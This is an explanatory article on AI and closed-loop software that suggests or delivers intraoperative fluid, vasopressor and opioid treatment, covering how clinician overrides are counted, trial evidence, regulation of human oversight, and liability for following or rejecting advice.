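# AI Suggestions for Blood Pressure, Fluid and Pain Treatment: Clinician Authority, Overrides and Learning from Them

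## What a treatment suggestion is and what counts as an override

Some hospital monitors and record systems now suggest treatments as well as display measurements. A treatment suggestion is a proposal for a specific treatment, such as a quantity of intravenous fluid, a dose of a drug that raises blood pressure, or a dose of an opioid for pain. It takes effect only if a clinician carries it out. An override is a clinician's decision to decline the suggestion or give something different. The clinician keeps final authority, with both the power and the duty to decide what the patient receives.

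The definitions look simple, but they become harder to apply once one follows a real suggestion through an operation.

### One suggestion, from the pressure wave to the patient

Acumen Assisted Fluid Management (AFM) is software from the device maker Edwards Lifesciences that prompts anaesthetists when extra fluid would probably make a patient's heart pump more blood. Maheshwari, Malhotra and Bao (2021), in *Assisted Fluid Management Software Guidance for Intraoperative Fluid Administration*, tested it in 330 adults having major non-cardiac surgery at nine US hospitals. Each patient was anaesthetised and on a ventilator, with a thin tube in an artery. A sensor on the tube picks up the pressure wave of each heartbeat, and the monitor uses the wave's shape to estimate the stroke volume, which is the amount of blood the heart ejects in one beat. AFM is meant to increase this volume.

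The anaesthetist first enters some settings, the main one being the rise in stroke volume that would make a 500 ml bolus (a set volume of fluid, run in quickly) worth giving, which can be 10, 15 or 20 per cent. The software prompts more often at lower thresholds. The anaesthetist also enters the most fluid they intend to give on the software's suggestions over the whole operation. No suggestions appear until they enter this maximum, according to Innolitics' *Acumen Assisted Fluid Management (AFM) Software Feature* (2020), which reproduces the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) decision summary.

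From then on the software keeps estimating what another bolus would do, using the pressure wave and this patient's response to earlier boluses. When the estimate passes the chosen threshold, a prompt appears. If there is too little information for an estimate, the prompt proposes a test bolus instead. In both cases the anaesthetist chooses the volume, the type of fluid and the speed. The people running the trial or the department therefore set the usual volume. *Investigating the effectiveness of an intraoperative decision support guided fluid therapy intervention* (Coeckelenbergh, Delaporte and colleagues, 2025), the protocol for a 2,000-patient trial of AFM, sets it at 250 ml and lets the anaesthetist give 100 or 500 ml if the situation calls for it.

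Suppose the prompt appears two hours into a bowel operation. The anaesthetist may give the 250 ml and enter the start time, stop time and volume. The software then compares stroke volume before and after. At the 15 per cent setting, a stroke volume of 60 ml should rise to at least 69 ml after 500 ml of fluid, and the software scales down the expected rise for a smaller bolus. The anaesthetist may instead give only 100 ml because they are worried about a weak heart, or press decline, which stops further prompts for five minutes. They may also be busy with a blocked breathing tube and never look at the screen.

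### Why extra fluid helps one patient and harms another

Mean arterial pressure is the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat. Anaesthetists commonly count anything below 65 mmHg as hypotension. Elmaleh, Guessous and Delvaux (2026), in *Precision perioperative AI*, link low pressure during surgery with heart injury, kidney injury and death, although an association like this cannot show that raising the pressure prevents them. To a good approximation,

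mean arterial pressure = stroke volume × heart rate × vascular resistance.

Cardiac output, the volume of blood the heart pumps each minute, is stroke volume times heart rate. Resistance reflects how narrow the small arteries are. A patient with very narrow arteries can have a normal pressure despite poor flow, while one with wide-open arteries can have a low pressure despite plenty of flow.

Fluid can raise stroke volume because more blood returning to the heart stretches the muscle before it contracts, and stretched muscle contracts harder, up to a point. The Frank–Starling curve, which plots stroke volume against filling, is steep at first and then flat. A patient on the steep part is fluid responsive. *Integrated haemodynamic monitoring of fluid responsiveness and fluid tolerance in critical care* (Mendes and Zentar, 2026) gives the usual criterion as a 10 to 15 per cent rise in cardiac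 output. On the flat part, the same amount of fluid mostly raises the pressure in the veins. Many patients are already on the flat part. *Appreciating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Transthoracic Echocardiography in Hemodynamic Assessments* cites a meta-analysis in which 52.9 per cent of patients responded to fluid, and in the earlier trial that Maheshwari and colleagues used as their benchmark, only 30 per cent of boluses raised stroke volume enough to count as a response.

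When a patient is on a ventilator, clinicians can estimate the patient's place on the curve before giving fluid. Each ventilator breath briefly impedes the return of blood to the heart, so stroke volume varies with the breathing, and it varies more on the steep part of the curve. The estimate is reliable only if the ventilator breaths are fairly deep (at least 8 ml per kilogram of predicted body weight), the heartbeat is regular and the patient makes no breathing effort of their own.

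Too little fluid leaves tissues short of oxygen, while excess fluid leaks into them, and waterlogged lungs and congested kidneys work badly. In critically ill adults, Mendes and Zentar associate fluid overload with kidney injury, fewer ventilator-free days and more deaths. A patient can face both dangers at once. A failing right ventricle may still pump a little more when given fluid, while the pressure in the veins behind it rises steeply. *The contemporary pulmonary artery catheter. Part 2* concludes that being fluid responsive is not the same as needing fluid. Declining a suggestion can therefore be the better decision for an anaesthetist even when the software's prediction is correct.

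Vasopressors raise blood pressure mainly by narrowing the arteries, which increases resistance. They also squeeze the veins, which pushes pooled blood back towards the heart. However, the narrowed arteries make the heart pump against a higher load. *Perioperative Intravascular Fluid Assessment and Monitoring* warns that careless use can be hazardous in a patient who is short of fluid, since the measured pressure may recover without restoring flow to the tissues.

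A clinician can treat low blood pressure with fluid or a vasopressor, but AFM makes suggestions only about fluid. Its label carries a warning that the suggestions concern stroke volume and cardiac output and are independent of mean arterial pressure, so a prompt can appear while the pressure is normal. An anaesthetist who goes by the pressure may then decline a suggestion that was accurate about stroke volume.

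An opioid suggestion during surgery relies on bodily signals alone, whereas one on the ward can also draw on what the patient reports. Pain is a felt experience, which an awake patient can usually report. Nociception is the nervous system's detection of injury and the body's response to it. It can occur under full anaesthesia, when an incision can still raise the patient's heart rate and blood pressure. Elmaleh and colleagues describe monitors that estimate nociception from signals such as brain waves, muscle activity and the pulse wave.

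### Alerts, suggestions and learned policies

An alert warns that something is happening or about to happen. The Hypotension Prediction Index, also from Edwards, estimates how likely a patient is to become hypotensive. *Advancing a Hybrid Decision-Making Model in Anesthesiology* (Duarte-Medrano, Nuño-Lámbarri and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which the monitor alerted the anaesthetist when the predicted risk passed 85 per cent. A written protocol then helped the anaesthetist find the cause and treat it. The alert itself contained no dose. Ignoring such an alert is therefore not the same as rejecting a treatment, and a clinician may reasonably decide to wait even after taking it seriously.

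A suggestion names a treatment at a particular moment, as AFM does when it proposes a bolus now. The updated Edwards monitor that FDA cleared in December 2025 provides both an index and AFM's suggestions (FDA, 2025). In its official description, the index is additional information "for reference only", while AFM offers fluid suggestions and leaves the decision to the clinician. Both come with a caution against basing a treatment decision on the output alone.

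A policy is a rule, often learned from the records of past patients, that assigns a treatment to every state a patient might be in. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, researchers have trained policies that propose doses of fluid and vasopressor every few hours.

Overrides are harder to define when the suggestions come from a policy. If the policy suggests 0.12 micrograms of a vasopressor per kilogram per minute and the doctor gives 0.10, someone has to decide whether that is a different treatment or the same one rounded off. Earlier overrides also affect later suggestions. When a doctor withholds fluid at noon, the patient's condition changes, and the policy bases its four o'clock suggestion on that changed condition.

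### Open loop and closed loop

An open-loop system proposes a treatment, and a person must either give it or approve each dose before a pump delivers it. A closed-loop system measures the patient and adjusts the treatment itself, with a person supervising. FDA defines a closed-loop system as one that uses sensors, a control algorithm and actuators (such as a drug pump) to adjust treatment automatically based on feedback from the patient.

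AFM's designers first built it as a completely closed loop, according to the review *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems*, but Edwards now sells it as a recommender. US regulation classes such a product as an "adjunctive open loop fluid therapy recommender", and the Federal Register (2024) order that codified the class specifies that these products are not intended to direct therapy independently. The order also lists the risk that over-reliance on the software can lead to missed treatment or fluid overload. FDA thus counts on clinicians' judgement as a safeguard while recognising that they may stop exercising it. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it.

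Closed-loop control is already in clinical trials. The system in *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension* gives a vasoconstrictor and fluid automatically when blood pressure drops. *Computer-assisted Individualized Hemodynamic Management*, a randomised trial of 38 patients, combined closed-loop control of blood pressure with open-loop suggestions for fluid in the same patient.

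A paper's title is an unreliable guide to whether a system is open-loop or closed-loop. In *A Pilot Study Assessing a Closed-Loop System for Goal-Directed Fluid Therapy*, the anaesthetist accepted or refused every 100 ml bolus the system proposed, so the system was open-loop for the purpose of counting overrides.

### What each response leaves in the record

Studying a suggestion afterwards requires a record of the patient's state when it appeared, the suggestion itself, the clinician's response, the treatment the patient actually got, and the outcome. The table shows what each response to the 250 ml suggestion contributes.

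| What the anaesthetist does | How it counts | Treatment on record | What the outcome can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 250 ml | Following | 250 ml | The response to the suggested dose |
| Gives 100 ml | Modification, a form of override | 100 ml | The response to the smaller dose |
| Declines | Override | No fluid, or a vasopressor instead | How the patient fared without the bolus |
| Does not notice the prompt | Neither, since nobody made a decision | Whatever was already running | How the patient fared without the bolus |
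| Gives fluid with no prompt showing | Not a response to a suggestion | The volume the anaesthetist chose | The response to the anaesthetist's own bolus |

Real logs do not always keep these rows separate. Because AFM leaves the volume open, a 100 ml bolus after a prompt is recorded as an accepted suggestion. It is a modification only if the department or the trial has made 250 ml part of the advice. The accounting table in FDA's summary divides all of AFM's prompts into accepted and declined, with no column for prompts that nobody saw, so any such prompt must have been counted as one or the other.

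This affects the override rate, the share of suggestions shown that clinicians declined or modified. Suppose anaesthetists give the full 250 ml after 60 of 100 prompts, give less after 20, decline 15 and miss 5. The override rate is 35 per cent. If the smaller boluses were logged as accepted and the missed prompts as declined, the recorded rate would be 20 per cent.

Even an accepted suggestion may not produce a usable outcome. AFM analyses a bolus only if it is between 100 and 500 ml and runs in at 1 to 10 litres an hour. According to the label, clinicians should also discard a bolus from the analysis if something else could have changed the stroke volume in the meantime, such as a vasopressor, a change in the patient's position or sudden bleeding. A declined suggestion provides even less information, because no fluid was given and nobody knows whether stroke volume would have risen. FDA's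 summary lists this as a limitation of the AFM study.

### Following and agreement

A report that clinicians and software "matched" in most cases can describe either of two measurements:

- Following: the screen proposes 250 ml, the anaesthetist reads it and gives 250 ml.
- Agreement: the software would have proposed 250 ml but displays nothing, and the anaesthetist gives 250 ml.

The stored numbers are identical in both cases, but the proposal could have influenced the anaesthetist only in the first.

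The pilot study of 100 ml fluid boluses measured how often anaesthetists followed the system's suggestions. The system suggested 205 boluses for 19 patients, and the anaesthetists accepted 165, or 80 per cent. Duarte-Medrano and colleagues cite a study of orthopaedic patients that measured agreement, in which the chatbot Gemini's choice of anaesthetic method matched the anaesthetists' decisions in 68.5 per cent of cases. Because the two percentages measure different things, they don't show that the fluid system gave better advice.

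A high following rate may reflect good advice or automation bias. It also includes clinicians who would have given the fluid anyway, so it overstates how much the software changed their behaviour. Measuring that change requires a comparison group that never sees the prompts. High agreement may not reflect good advice either, because software trained on a hospital's records can match its doctors by reproducing their habits, including bad ones. Agreement also does not predict whether clinicians will follow a suggestion. An anaesthetist who would otherwise have chosen 100 ml may well give 250 ml if the software suggests it.

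The pilot study also shows how much depends on how investigators interpret refusals. Its design counted them against the system, and an independent committee stopped the study after the planned interim analysis because anaesthetists had accepted fewer than 95 per cent of the proposed boluses in 8 of the 19 patients. Yet 26 of the 40 refusals came when the readings behind the proposal were invalid, for instance because of an irregular heartbeat or a poor pulse signal. In those cases, the clinicians seem to have done what an open-loop design needs them to do. The other 14 were disagreements about the right response to valid readings, and counting refusals cannot establish who was right.

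### Three practical questions

A hospital or manufacturer must decide whether the software waits for a person to make each treatment decision or acts within limits while a person watches. If a person decides, it also needs to know whether clinicians follow good suggestions and reject bad ones, and this requires a way to judge suggestions that does not depend on the clinicians' own choices. If some rejections are right, developers may be able to use them to improve the software. AFM does not use rejections this way. It adapts to a patient's responses to fluid during the operation, but according to Innolitics it does not use those data for future patients, and a declined prompt gives it no new fluid response to adapt to.

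## Deciding whether the software should suggest or act

A manufacturer has to decide how much its software may do before a person steps in, and a hospital inherits that decision when it buys the product. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems*, a 2022 review of ten fluid systems, grades automation on two scales. On the first, the software may propose each dose, deliver it once a clinician approves, or deliver it without approval. On the second, either a clinician or the software sets the goal, such as a target blood pressure. The table combines the two scales and adds alerts.

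| Arrangement | Who sets the goal | Who decides each dose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Clinician | Clinician | Hypotension Prediction Index |
| Suggestion | Clinician | Clinician, after seeing a proposal | AFM |
| Approval before delivery | Clinician | Software, subject to a clinician's veto | The French pilot study of 100 ml boluses |
| Supervised closed loop | Clinician | Software, while a clinician watches | Vasopressor controllers in the trials below |
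| Closed loop that sets its own goal | Software | Software | None of the ten systems |
| Full automation | Software, which also chooses the therapy and when to start or stop it | Software | None of the ten systems |

Software lower in the table isn't necessarily more sophisticated. RenalGuard, a kidney-protection device, runs a closed loop on a single rule, infusing as much fluid as the patient passes in urine. Burn Navigator, a system for patients with severe burns, forecasts the next hour's urine output from the patient's details and injuries, but only recommends an infusion rate.

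AFM, which began as a closed loop before Edwards acquired it in 2014, shows that a suggestion can differ very little from automatic control. Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted Individualized Hemodynamic Management Reduces Intraoperative Hypotension in Intermediate- and High-risk Surgery*, state that AFM's core algorithm is the one they used in their earlier closed-loop experiments. If an anaesthetist accepted every prompt, the patient would get the same treatment as under the closed loop, apart from short delays. The clinician therefore adds only refusals, changes of volume and delay, and whether AFM should suggest or act depends on whether those are worth having.

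According to the 2022 review, regulators generally find suggestion tools safer and easier to approve. A company therefore has a reason to prefer them even if a closed loop would treat patients better, so the fact that Edwards sells AFM as a suggestion tool doesn't settle whether the software should suggest or act.

### The case for letting software act

Keeping blood pressure steady by hand takes constant attention, but clinicians have other tasks. Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, report that clinicians typically respond more than two minutes after hypotension begins. They also cite observational data showing that patients on norepinephrine, the vasopressor most used in these settings, spent about half of their treatment time outside the intended pressure range. Fluid protocols have a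 similar problem. Even in studies designed to assess goal-directed therapy, in which staff give fluid according to measured blood flow, they applied the protocol only 60 to 87 per cent of the time.

A closed-loop vasopressor system removes the wait. Most of the recent ones use a proportional–integral–derivative controller, a standard piece of engineering that also runs ovens and cruise control. It works from the error, meaning the gap between the target pressure and the measured one:

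change in dose = a × (error now) + b × (error accumulated so far) + c × (how fast the error is changing)

If the target is 75 mmHg and the pressure is 69, the error is 6 and the first term raises the dose. The second term raises it further if the pressure has been low for several minutes. The third lowers it if the pressure is already climbing, so that the pressure doesn't overshoot the target. The designers choose a, b and c and limit how high the dose may go and how quickly it may change, and the software doesn't learn from past patients.

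Three small randomised trials have compared automatic control of norepinephrine with manual adjustment. *Automated closed-loop versus manually controlled norepinephrine infusion* (2021) tested a controller during abdominal surgery. Joosten and colleagues used a similar controller in abdominal and orthopaedic surgery and combined it with AFM's fluid suggestions, while clinicians followed the same strategy by hand for the comparison group. *Control of Postoperative Hypotension Using a Closed-Loop System for Norepinephrine Infusion* (2022), by Desebbe, Rinehart and colleagues, compared a controller with adjustment by nurses in intensive care during the two hours after heart surgery.

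| Trial | Patients | Definition of hypotension | Time hypotensive, closed loop | Time hypotensive, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Automated closed-loop versus manually controlled norepinephrine infusion* | 30 | Below 90% of the patient's usual pressure | 1.6% | 15.4% |
| Joosten and colleagues | 38 | Below 90% of the patient's usual pressure | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| Desebbe and colleagues | 40 | Below 65 mmHg | 1.4% | 12.5% |

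The heart surgery trial also shows why the difference is so large. Over two hours the controller changed the infusion rate a median of 581 times, or about once every 12 seconds, while the nurses changed it 13 times, or about once every nine minutes. The controller was also better at avoiding too much drug. Its patients spent 3.2 per cent of the time above the target range with norepinephrine still running, compared with 20.6 per cent for the nurses' patients.

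These effects are too large to dismiss as chance, but the trials favoured the computer in some ways. The controller's only task was to control the same measure the investigators used to judge it. In the trial by Joosten and colleagues, the principal investigator had to supervise the computer systems in person, while an anaesthetist from outside the study ran the manual protocol, and both knew which group they were treating. Several of the investigators had financial interests in companies that develop such systems. Manual control was also unusually poor. Patients in that group were hypotensive for 21.5 per cent of the operation, when the team's earlier data had led it to expect about 12 per cent. The 1.2 per cent in the computer-controlled group would still be a large improvement on the expected figure.

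Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, pooled the six randomised trials they found outside childbirth, with 215 patients in all. In the five trials that measured pressure control, the closed loop raised the time within target by 34 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20 to 47) and cut the time in hypotension by 18 points (8 to 29).

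The benefit to patients is much less clear. The pooled risk of a major complication was 0.73 times as high with a closed loop, but the confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 3.44, so the true effect could be a large benefit or a large harm. None of the trials that reported time in intensive care found a significant difference. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues say the pressure results came entirely from surgical patients, but their count of 176 includes 18 people with severe brain injury in intensive care. Most of the trials followed the controller for only two to four hours.

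In 2008 Merouani and colleagues tested a closed loop in 39 patients with septic shock who were coming off norepinephrine. The review *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure* reports a median duration of shock of 28.5 hours with the closed loop and 57.5 hours without it. However, the investigators counted shock as over when the norepinephrine stopped, and in the closed-loop group the controller determined when that happened. A controller that weaned patients faster would therefore have shortened the measured duration of shock even if they recovered no sooner. Over the first 28 days, patients in the closed-loop group had a median of 3 days free of intensive care and the others had 7, a difference that could easily be chance.

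Research on people working with AI in general offers a different argument for automatic control. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared in tasks that required a decision, and a clinician who receives a treatment suggestion has to make one. If the software makes better decisions than the clinician, leaving the final decision to the clinician may therefore make the results worse.

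Combining people with AI produced better results than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. On average, combinations also did better than people working alone, so a hospital that refuses to automate could still gain from suggestions. However, most of the experiments did not involve dosing drugs.

Later trials with doctors have had mixed results. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave doctors written diagnostic cases, and those with access to the chatbot GPT-4 did barely better than those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored well above both groups. A second trial, in 2025, tested patient management instead of diagnosis. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 is now an old model, and neither trial involved a patient whose condition was changing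 by the minute.

Whether the software should suggest or act should depend on whether it or the clinician is better at the particular decision. The trials suggest that the controller is better at holding a chosen pressure with norepinephrine. There is no comparable evidence for choosing the pressure, or for deciding whether a patient who would respond to fluid should have it.

### The case for leaving each dose to a person

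A controller can only work as well as its measurements allow. Felippe and colleagues divide the failures into those of the sensor, the algorithm, and the links between monitor, computer and pump. A pressure cuff gives a reading only about once a minute, so the patient can deteriorate between readings. A finger sensor reads continuously, but movement, shivering and narrowed blood vessels distort the signal, and vasopressors narrow blood vessels. A tube in an artery is the most reliable source, although someone can still set it at the wrong height. If the signal drops out and the software keeps using the last good reading, it may keep dosing for a pressure that has since changed.

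*A Pilot Study Assessing a Closed-Loop System for Goal-Directed Fluid Therapy* gives some idea of how often anaesthetists reject a controller's decisions. At two French university hospitals, in Nîmes and Montpellier, the controller ran an infusion pump, and a senior anaesthetist could stop a bolus if the readings used to predict fluid response were invalid, the pulse signal was poor, the patient showed no sign of needing fluid, or the device malfunctioned. The investigators planned to enrol 42 patients but ended the study after a review of the first 19. To continue, they needed anaesthetists to have accepted at least 95 per cent of the boluses in at least 17 of those patients, but this happened in 11.

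The 95 per cent rule was stricter than it looks, because a single refusal failed the test in any patient with fewer than 20 proposed boluses, and half of the patients had nine or fewer. The investigators later called the target too stringent. They also noted that doctors predict fluid responsiveness correctly only about half the time, which makes doctors' agreement a doubtful standard for judging a machine. Inexperience may also explain some of the refusals, since anaesthetists disagreed with 38 to 47 per cent of the proposals in three of the first five patients.

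The reasons anaesthetists refused boluses matter more than how often they refused. They refused 26 because the signals were invalid. Without the veto, patients would have received 2.6 litres of fluid between them, based on readings the anaesthetists could tell were wrong. The study excluded patients with known heart-rhythm problems, but some patients developed an irregular heartbeat during the operation.

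Someone who favours automatic control could cite the same 26 refusals in its support. If the software had detected the bad signals and made no proposal, the overall acceptance rate would have been 92 per cent (165 of 179 proposals) instead of 80. Better signal checks might therefore remove most of the need for a veto. The other 14 refusals were disagreements over valid readings, which are harder to eliminate through engineering. The investigators reported no adverse events related to the system.

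The system nicknamed McSleepy went further by controlling the whole anaesthetic. Zaouter, Hemmerling and colleagues (2016), in *The Feasibility of a Completely Automated Total IV Anesthesia Drug Delivery System*, tested it in 20 patients having heart surgery with a bypass machine. It adjusted propofol for unconsciousness, the opioid remifentanil for pain, and rocuronium to relax the muscles. Kim, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Decisions*, report that it used a brain-wave index, an index of nociception and the muscles' response to small electrical pulses.

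McSleepy ran the anaesthetic without a manual override in 16 of the 20 patients, or 80 per cent, with a confidence interval of 53 to 95 per cent. Technical problems led to overrides in the other four. Zaouter and colleagues left those four out of the final analysis, so their figures for quality of control (good or excellent depth of anaesthesia for 70 per cent of the time, and inadequate pain control for 3 per cent) describe only the patients in whom the machine kept working. They concluded that the system could be used successfully and safely. A hospital might fairly focus instead on the one patient in five who needed someone to take over the anaesthetic, since a trial of 20 can't show how well a less attentive team would do this on an ordinary day.

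More sophisticated logic can make a controller worse. Felippe and colleagues describe a system for mothers having caesarean sections that chose between two vasopressors according to blood pressure and heart rate. Its designers then built a version that also sped up the dose as pressure fell and slowed it as pressure rose. The typical gap between actual and target pressure grew from 9.5 to 13.1 per cent, and pressure varied more, probably because the new version treated noise from the finger sensor as real changes in the patient.

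Clinicians have some relevant information that the sensors don't measure. For example, the anaesthetist can hear a surgeon say that they are about to clamp a large vessel. In AFM's main study, clinicians' reasons for declining prompts included a normal blood pressure, a stage of the operation at which fluid was unsuitable, and a preference for a vasopressor. The software's prediction about stroke volume could still have been correct in each case.

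A controller that works well can also be dangerous, because a vasopressor can hold up the pressure of a patient who is short of fluid. If a patient starts to bleed slowly out of sight under manual control, the pressure falls and somebody asks why. A closed loop raises the norepinephrine and keeps the pressure at 75, so the only warning is the rising dose. The monitor therefore needs an alarm on the dose as well as on the pressure. The system that Joosten and colleagues tested had a further safeguard, since AFM was also tracking blood flow and could prompt for fluid.

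The existing trials are too small to reveal much about rare failures. Across the six vasopressor trials, closed-loop controllers treated 106 patients. Even if a controller seriously injured one patient in 200, there would be a 59 per cent chance that none of those 106 was seriously injured by it. The best argument for keeping a person close to each decision is that people can apply general knowledge to situations no designer foresaw.

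How closely someone should supervise the software is a separate question, because every system in these trials already had a supervisor. The 2022 review lists concerns raised at an FDA workshop that supervisors of closed loops may lose track of the patient's condition, become complacent and let their skills fade. The better the controller works, the less practice they get at taking over. Asking for approval before each dose keeps them involved, but Felippe and colleagues warn that it also brings back the delay and workload that automation was meant to remove.

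### What final authority means in law

US law gives the clinician final authority over AFM by describing what the product is for. According to the FDA decision summary that Innolitics reproduces, "the decision to administer a fluid bolus is made by the clinician", after a review of the patient's circulation. The agency relied on that review when it judged that a software fault would probably cause only minor injury, because the clinician would have other vital signs to go by. Edwards also had to test the product with 15 nurse anaesthetists and 15 anaesthetists in a simulated operating room, where assessors checked whether they looked at the patient's circulation before giving a bolus. The software also has a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about a particular prompt. Once the total volume passes the maximum the clinician entered, it makes no more suggestions until the clinician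 raises the maximum or ends the session.

A US statute exempts some software that advises clinicians from FDA regulation as a device. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse a medical image or a signal from a monitoring device, and clinicians must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently instead of relying mainly on the software. AFM does not qualify because it analyses the pressure wave. A sepsis policy that used only laboratory results and notes from the record might qualify if clinicians could inspect its reasoning, but many learned policies would have difficulty meeting that condition. FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support added that clinicians making urgent decisions have little time to consider other information and so are more likely to rely too heavily on the software. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026 and became more lenient towards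 software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. Software that analyses signals still does not qualify for the exemption, so the revision makes little difference to products like AFM.

In 2023, FDA issued separate, nonbinding guidance for manufacturers of closed-loop devices, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*. Clinicians don't approve individual doses in a closed loop, so they exercise final authority by setting the target, watching and intervening. The guidance therefore concentrates on how the device detects bad sensor data, what it falls back to when the loop can't be trusted, and whether users understand its state well enough to take over.

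The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The amount of oversight required depends on the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy. The article doesn't require a person to approve each dose, so a supervised closed loop could comply. The simplest closed loops, such as a basic controller with fixed settings, may fall outside the Act because its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A policy learned from patient records is much more clearly covered.

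These duties are not yet in force. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives both new dates. Medical device law applies in the meantime.

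### How mock jurors judge clinicians who follow or override advice

A doctor with final authority can also be blamed for exercising that authority. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to act as jurors in a case about a drug dose. Each read one of four versions, in which the AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version.

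When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favorably than those who rejected it. When it recommended the unusual dose, doctors gained no similar protection by rejecting it and giving standard care. Participants seemed to consider both whether the treatment was standard and whether the doctor had followed the AI, so overriding the AI to give standard care provided less legal protection than one might expect.

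A later experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025), found a sharper penalty for disagreeing with the software. Participants judged a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed. About 73 per cent sided with the patient if an AI had spotted the bleed, compared with 50 per cent if the AI had missed it too. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms reduced the penalty.

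Real trials differ from these experiments. Jurors deliberate together, hear expert witnesses and take instructions from a judge, and many claims settle before they reach a jury. Neither experiment involved an anaesthetist who declined a fluid prompt during an operation. But the results suggest that if a log of declined prompts could end up in court, some clinicians will accept suggestions they doubt, particularly when those suggestions agree with normal practice. The hospital would then lose some of the independent judgement it wanted to keep by choosing a tool that only makes suggestions. A brief reason recorded at the time of the override, together with the software's known error rate, would give a jury a better basis for judging the decision than the disagreement alone.

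### When each choice is defensible

Speed is the easiest condition to check. In the heart surgery trial, the controller changed the norepinephrine dose every 12 seconds. No clinician could review every change, and any who tried would soon be approving them without looking. In the French pilot, anaesthetists had a median of nine fluid boluses to consider per operation, each given over six minutes, so they had time to think about each one. Norepinephrine is therefore a natural candidate for a closed loop, while for fluid the software can suggest a bolus and wait for the clinician to decide.

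Reversibility supports the same conclusion. An adjustment to a norepinephrine infusion takes effect within about three to five minutes, so a controller with frequent readings can soon correct a modest mistake. Clinicians can't remove a litre of fluid that quickly. Small boluses help, because the clinician can stop after any one of them, but the volumes add up. With opioids, how safely a mistake can be corrected depends on the drug and the setting. Remifentanil wears off within minutes and McSleepy's patients were on ventilators, whereas a long-acting opioid can stop the breathing of a patient asleep on a ward.

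A closed loop should run only when its signal is good enough, and signal quality can change during an operation. Blood pressure readings from a tube in an artery are a much more reliable basis for a controller than readings from a cuff. In an early trial of automatic phenylephrine, another vasopressor, staff had to interrupt the system in 7 of 60 patients because the monitoring failed, mostly because of shivering. The system should monitor its own inputs. When they deteriorate, it should stop adjusting the dose, keep the current rate or switch to a safe rate that the clinicians chose beforehand, and call someone. A hospital should not run the loop unless it can guarantee that someone will come.

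The hardest condition to meet is agreement on the target, because a controller follows whatever target it is given and doctors disagree about what that should be. The trials aimed for 65 to 75 mmHg after heart surgery, 80 to 90 after high-risk abdominal surgery, and within 10 per cent of the patient's usual pressure during operations. The American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025) covers two randomised trials of more active or more personalised blood pressure management, neither of which reduced complications. It quotes Legrand and colleagues, who want researchers to look for the real causes of surgical risk instead of aiming for higher pressures. If they are right, a closed loop could keep blood pressure almost exactly on target and still do patients little good.

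The dispute over which blood pressure to target is a reason to let a clinician choose it, and to expect less from automation than the pressure charts suggest. It is a weaker reason to make someone adjust the pump by hand, because doing so doesn't make the target any more correct. Among the systems in the trials, Joosten and colleagues' combination fits these conditions best. The anaesthetist chose the pressure, the controller maintained it with a fast-acting drug, and a person had to approve any fluid, which could not be taken back once given.

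## Blood pressure during surgery: trials of alerts that clinicians could ignore

The Hypotension Prediction Index alerts anaesthetists when blood pressure is likely to fall but, unlike the same manufacturer's fluid suggestions, does not recommend a treatment. Its trial results therefore depend on both the software's accuracy and what anaesthetists did after each alert.

### How the index produces an alert

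According to the review *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*, the software extracts 23 features from the pressure wave and combines them into a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 20 seconds. A higher score means that hypotension lasting at least a minute is more likely within the next 15 minutes. The usual alert threshold is 85. In *AcumenTM hypotension prediction index guidance for prevention and treatment of hypotension*, a trial with no comparison group, an alert appeared only after two consecutive scores above 85, and staff could ignore it.

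A second screen helps the anaesthetist work out why the pressure may be about to fall. It shows vascular resistance, how much stroke volume varies with each ventilator breath, and how fast the pressure rises at each beat. A slow rise suggests that the heart is contracting weakly. *Hypotension prediction index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension* (Lai, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a trial in Taiwan, used a protocol with six options: fluid, a vasopressor, an inotrope (a drug that makes the heart contract harder), fluid with either drug, or observation. An anaesthetist who checked the screen and decided to wait was therefore still following the protocol, even though no treatment would appear in the log.

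### Whether the score adds anything to the pressure reading

*Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index*, a narrative review, reports the developers' original validation, in which Hatib and colleagues used data from 554 surgical and intensive care patients. Fifteen minutes ahead, the index detected 88 per cent of hypotensive events and correctly gave no warning in 87 per cent of the cases without one. Five minutes ahead, both figures were 92 per cent.

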